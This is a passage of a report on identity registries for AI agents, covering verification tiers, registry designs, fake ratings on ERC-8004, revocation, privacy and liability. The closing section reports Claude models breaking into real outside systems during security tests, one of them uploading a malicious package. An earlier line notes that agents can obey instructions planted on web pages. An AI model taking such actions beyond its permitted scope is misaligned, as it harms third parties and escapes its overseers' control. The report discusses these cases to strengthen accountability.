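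2. It connects, and the invoicing agent presents an ordinary website certificate showing that it controls the domain. The payment agent can present its own ANS certificate in return, so the supplier knows who is calling.
3. It compares the website certificate with a fingerprint of the certificate published in DNS.
4. It fetches the log entry and checks that the entry is genuine and records the same certificate.
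5. It checks that the agent's latest entry is not a revocation.

Courtney and colleagues call the check Bronze if the software stops after step 2, Silver if after step 3, and Gold if it completes all five. A higher label means that the caller checked more thoroughly, not that the agent is more trustworthy.

In step 4 the software doesn't need to download the whole log. The log's operator calculates a hash H of every entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until one hash remains, which it signs. For a log with four entries, a, b, c and d, the final hash is

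R = H(H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)))

To check entry c, the software needs only H(d) and H(H(a), H(b)). It hashes c, combines the three values and compares the result with R. If anyone had altered c, the result would not match. Checking an entry in a log of n entries requires about log₂ n hashes, so 20 are enough for a million entries.

Passing all five steps proves that the agent's operator controls the domain and declared this version at a certain time. But an impostor who registers a domain that closely resembles the supplier's would also pass. An operator can add a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies a company, but this is optional.

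A bank could check a visiting assistant in much the same way, starting from the certificate in step 2. The customer's permission would still have to be sent separately, in an access token.

### Other registry designs

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five other systems. Some of the researchers were building two of these systems, AGNTCY's directory and the NANDA Index, so the researchers' preference for decentralised registries deserves some caution. The table combines the paper's descriptions with newer information on which systems are in use.

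| System | Who may register | What it checks | Can outsiders look an agent up? | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Anyone with a GitHub account, plus proof of domain control for domain-based names | The account and the domain, not the code | Yes, but it lists tools for agents, not the agents themselves | Still a preview in July 2026 |
| A2A Agent Cards | Anyone with a website | Only the website's own certificate | Yes, if they already know the website | In use, with no central list |
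| AGNTCY Agent Directory | Publishers who sign their records | Who published the record and whether it has changed | Yes, unless the record is private | In early use |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Organisations, for their own agents | The organisation's accounts and access rules | No, as the directory serves the organisation itself | Available to Microsoft's business customers |
| NANDA Index | Operators who list an agent or link to another registry | Signatures on the record and on its claims | Yes, and the lookup can hide who is asking | Researchers were setting it up at MIT in 2025 |

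The MCP Registry, Entra Agent ID and Agent Cards would give a bank little help today in identifying an undeclared agent. The MCP Registry lists servers that offer tools to agents, and Entra Agent ID helps a company manage agents on its own systems. An Agent Card is a file in which an agent's provider describes the agent, and according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), nobody vouches for its accuracy. Most of the designs help one agent find another to work with, but a bank needs to identify an agent that has already contacted it. It can do that through a registry only if the agent's requests carry an identifier that the bank can look up.

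The systems also do very little to check claims about what an agent can do. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) criticises existing registries for this, and proposes testing the claims and recording the results on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter.

When the MCP Registry opened in September 2025, the project invited users to report spam, malicious code and impostors, which the maintainers can then remove (Model Context Protocol, 2025). According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry's data may still be reset before the final release. A working group charter gave no date for that release (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

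GoDaddy, which sells domain names, opened an ANS registry in February this year, according to TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?*. Anyone can browse its agents, as GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* explains. MuleSoft's *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS* shows that companies can register agents from MuleSoft's software for managing business systems. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it would take on ANS, and did so on 10 November. By then the specification had seven documents and the support of eleven organisations, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring Verifiable Identity and Discovery* (2026). It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* reports that AGNTCY's directory can now check an agent's ANS identity. ANS is in real use, but the support of eleven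 organisations doesn't show how many agents have registered.

### Names that carry their registry

An agent may already have an identifier that isn't a domain, such as an account number on a platform. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, published a scheme in September that keeps the existing identifier and adds the name of a registry:

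F = Normalize(I) . S

An agent's registered name is its existing identifier, rewritten so that DNS can handle it, followed by the registry's suffix. If the agent of abc.com registers under the suffix atiagent.cn, its name becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. The suffix shows which registry checked the agent, and DNS can look up the whole name.

A central root keeps a list of approved registries, which register agents and publish their details. Separate services called resolvers copy these details and answer searches. If a registry turned out to be malicious, the root would announce its removal, and the resolvers would stop returning its agents. A bank would therefore need to trust the root instead of judging every registry itself.

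Researchers from China's internet registry and Alibaba Cloud built a prototype that registered an agent in 58 milliseconds on average and handled more than 29,000 searches a second. These figures suggest that speed won't be the main difficulty, but they don't show how well registries would detect false applicants or whether other countries would accept the root.

### What happened in an open registry

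The best evidence on how people use an agent registry comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains. It opened on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon spread to BNB Smart Chain and Base. Anyone can register an agent, and other users can rate it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to 13 May.

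Researchers found 173,473 registrations. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid description file and a declared service, or about 7% overall. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description, and operators had created 48% in batches, including one batch of 182.

The ratings were also unreliable. Owners can't rate their own agents, but they can get around this by opening other accounts. The researchers flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, as apparently coordinated fake accounts. Without those accounts' ratings, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have had no valid rating left.

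The registry also accepts ratings of almost any size. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, one more rating of

v = (n + 1)t − nm

moves the mean to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero. The median cost of posting a rating was at most 5.5 cents.

The standard warns against relying on unfiltered averages and leaves other services to judge the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that these services don't exist yet.

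### Deciding what counts as one agent

Unlike a person, a software agent is easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues argue that unless an identity is tied to particular hardware, nothing can guarantee that only one copy of an agent is running under it.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed rules for assigning IDs. A new session gets a new ID, while a saved session keeps its old one when reopened. If a session splits into two branches, each gets its own ID, linked to the original. If the underlying model changes, so does the part of the ID that names the system. Users could avoid having their sessions linked by copying an old conversation into a new session by hand. Detecting this might require comparing users' inputs, which the researchers would reserve for high-stakes uses.

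ANS identifies software versions instead of sessions. Every change to an agent's code or settings requires a new version number and a new registration. The domain stays the same, so the agent's reputation can follow it through updates. But if an operator runs 1,000 copies of version 1.4.2 on one domain, they all have the same name. Someone filing a complaint could identify the operator and the version but not the copy.

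The two approaches work well together. The operator could register each version, and the platform could add a number for each running copy. Only the platform would need to link that number to a customer.

### Matching the record to what runs

A certificate proves that the agent's software holds a private key, but different software could use the same key. An operator could pass an audit, then replace the model without registering the change. ANS provides for monitors that compare an agent's published files with the log, but they don't inspect the running program.

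The strongest available remedy is a processor with a trusted execution environment, which can measure the program it loads and sign the result so that outsiders can compare it with the registered version. Courtney and colleagues list this as future work. It would be harder for agents that call a model on another company's servers, because the operator's processor can measure only the harness, not the model.

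*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) suggests recording fingerprints of an agent's model and behaviour alongside its key and a record of who is liable. A mismatch could then reveal a cloned agent or a swapped model. But in Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, even classifiers trained on the same website and harness often named the wrong model, so a mismatch would justify investigating an agent but not suspending it. Software checks would not catch an agent that obeys instructions planted on a web page, because its code still matches the registered version.

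### False and repeated registrations

Registering an agent under ERC-8004 costs almost nothing, and nobody checks who is behind it. One person can therefore create thousands of identities and use them to praise an agent or outvote others. This is called a Sybil attack.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each person at most one master credential and tying all of that person's agents to it. People could still run as many agents as they liked, but others could see that ten apparently independent agents had one owner. It acknowledges that the necessary identity checks, which often rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, are hard to do at scale. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal registry that ties every agent to a registered person or company and prohibits unclear ownership. A fraudster could still set up a company, but that costs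 money.

Someone has to carry out a registry's checks properly. TrustArc, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking. Chan and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one, perhaps because the worst sites had the most to gain from a seal. An agent registry that approved everyone who paid could have the same effect.

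### Operators who never register

A registry can't make criminals register, and services can only put unregistered agents at a disadvantage, for example by limiting how fast they can work. Governments could go further and require IDs for large transfers, much as they already require identity checks for some payments.

HTTPS, which encrypts connections to websites, spread in a similar way. Browsers began to warn people about sites without it, though no central authority enforced it. Registration would have to be easy for people who run their own agents, or the rules would push them towards large platforms. Chan and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of HTTPS certificates, as a possible model.

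An impostor with a look-alike domain can get a valid HTTPS certificate, and could just as easily join an agent registry that checked only domains. But stricter registration requirements make stolen and borrowed IDs more valuable.

### Revoking an ID

ANS records each revocation in its public log and aims to update the lists of cancelled certificates within five minutes. An agent that sends one request a second could still send 300 in that time. NANDA's design uses credentials that often expire within five minutes, so a stolen one soon stops working even if nobody reports the theft.

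Revoking an agent's ID doesn't stop the agent, which can keep working at any service that doesn't check whether the ID is still valid. The company hosting the agent has to shut it down. Someone harmed by the agent may not be able to revoke its ID. In the ANS draft, the hosting company signs revocation requests, and the registration authority must also act if the domain changes hands. Outside monitors can report problems but can't revoke IDs. This stops competitors from revoking each other's IDs, but a victim needs someone at the platform or the registry to respond.

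### Privacy

Chan and colleagues compare an identifier that works across services to cookies, which track people across websites. Anyone who knew which agents handled a lot of money could also target them with planted instructions.

A 2025 paper suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only on an authorised request, as internet providers do for criminal investigations. Services would know that an accountable person existed without learning who it was. But the intermediary would have to keep a list of everyone's agents, which thieves would want and governments might demand to see. Entries in the ANS log also can't be deleted, so a person who registered an agent under their own domain would leave a permanent public trace.

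### Governance and liability

A registry's operator decides who may register and what happens in a dispute. In ANS, one company can run both the registration authority and the log, which could let it forge registrations. Courtney and colleagues propose publishing the log's final hash on an outside ledger and letting an agent register with one company while another keeps the log. Federating many registration authorities is still future work.

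According to It's FOSS, GoDaddy employees hold three of the five seats on ANS's steering committee. The project must hold an election within 12 months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats. Several registries will probably coexist in any case, because the designs rest on different sources of trust. Singh and colleagues call interoperability between them the critical gap.

Liability is even less settled. Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies AI systems by risk but doesn't say who is responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate. An agent has no legal standing, so a victim needs a person or company to pursue.

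A registry could list everyone who might be answerable for an agent, such as the user, the user's employer and an insurer. *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and ties each agent to one registered legal person. That link would give victims someone to sue, though legislators or courts would still have to decide when that person must pay.

### One incident with and without a registry

Suppose firm A, a furniture maker, runs a purchasing agent on a platform owned by firm B. Firm C sells timber and lets visitors reserve it for a day without an account. One night the agent misreads C's confirmation page as an error message and keeps retrying for hours, until it has reserved all the stock. C turns away customers and loses $40,000.

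Without a registry, C has only its logs. They show 6,000 reservations from addresses that belong to B, with B's signature if the platform signs its requests. A fingerprint might suggest which product made them. C can block all of B's addresses, but this also shuts out B's other customers. C then sends B the times and addresses and asks whose agent made the reservations.

If B keeps good records, it can find A within hours, but it may refuse to name a customer without a court order. If D, another timber merchant, lost its stock the same night, neither C nor D would know that one agent caused both losses.

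With a registry, the agent presents its ID with each request, so C can block that agent alone. The ANS draft has separate fields for the platform and for the customer whose agent it registers, so the record could name B as the platform and A as the customer. C reports the ID to B. B's staff see that D has reported the same ID, suspend the agent and save its logs. If the record hides A's name, C asks the intermediary for it.

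If C had required and stored IDs before the incident, the registry would make A much easier to find, but it wouldn't settle who pays for C's losses. A chose the task, B hosted the agent, another company supplied the model, and C's confirmation page may have been confusing. The record would show which version A had declared, but finding out why the agent kept trying would require the platform's logs.

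Some incidents reported this year resemble this kind of accident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

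In these cases the public learned where the intrusions came from because the company that ran the agents disclosed it. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real, presumably from its own records of the tests, which the victims could not see. The victims' logs could hardly have shown that the intruder believed it was in a simulation.

A voluntary registry would probably not have helped, because nobody registers agents for a simulation they believe is sealed off. An ID would have reached the victims only if Anthropic's systems had attached one automatically to every outgoing request, including requests from tests. The repository's staff could then have looked up the sender of the package and known whom to call.
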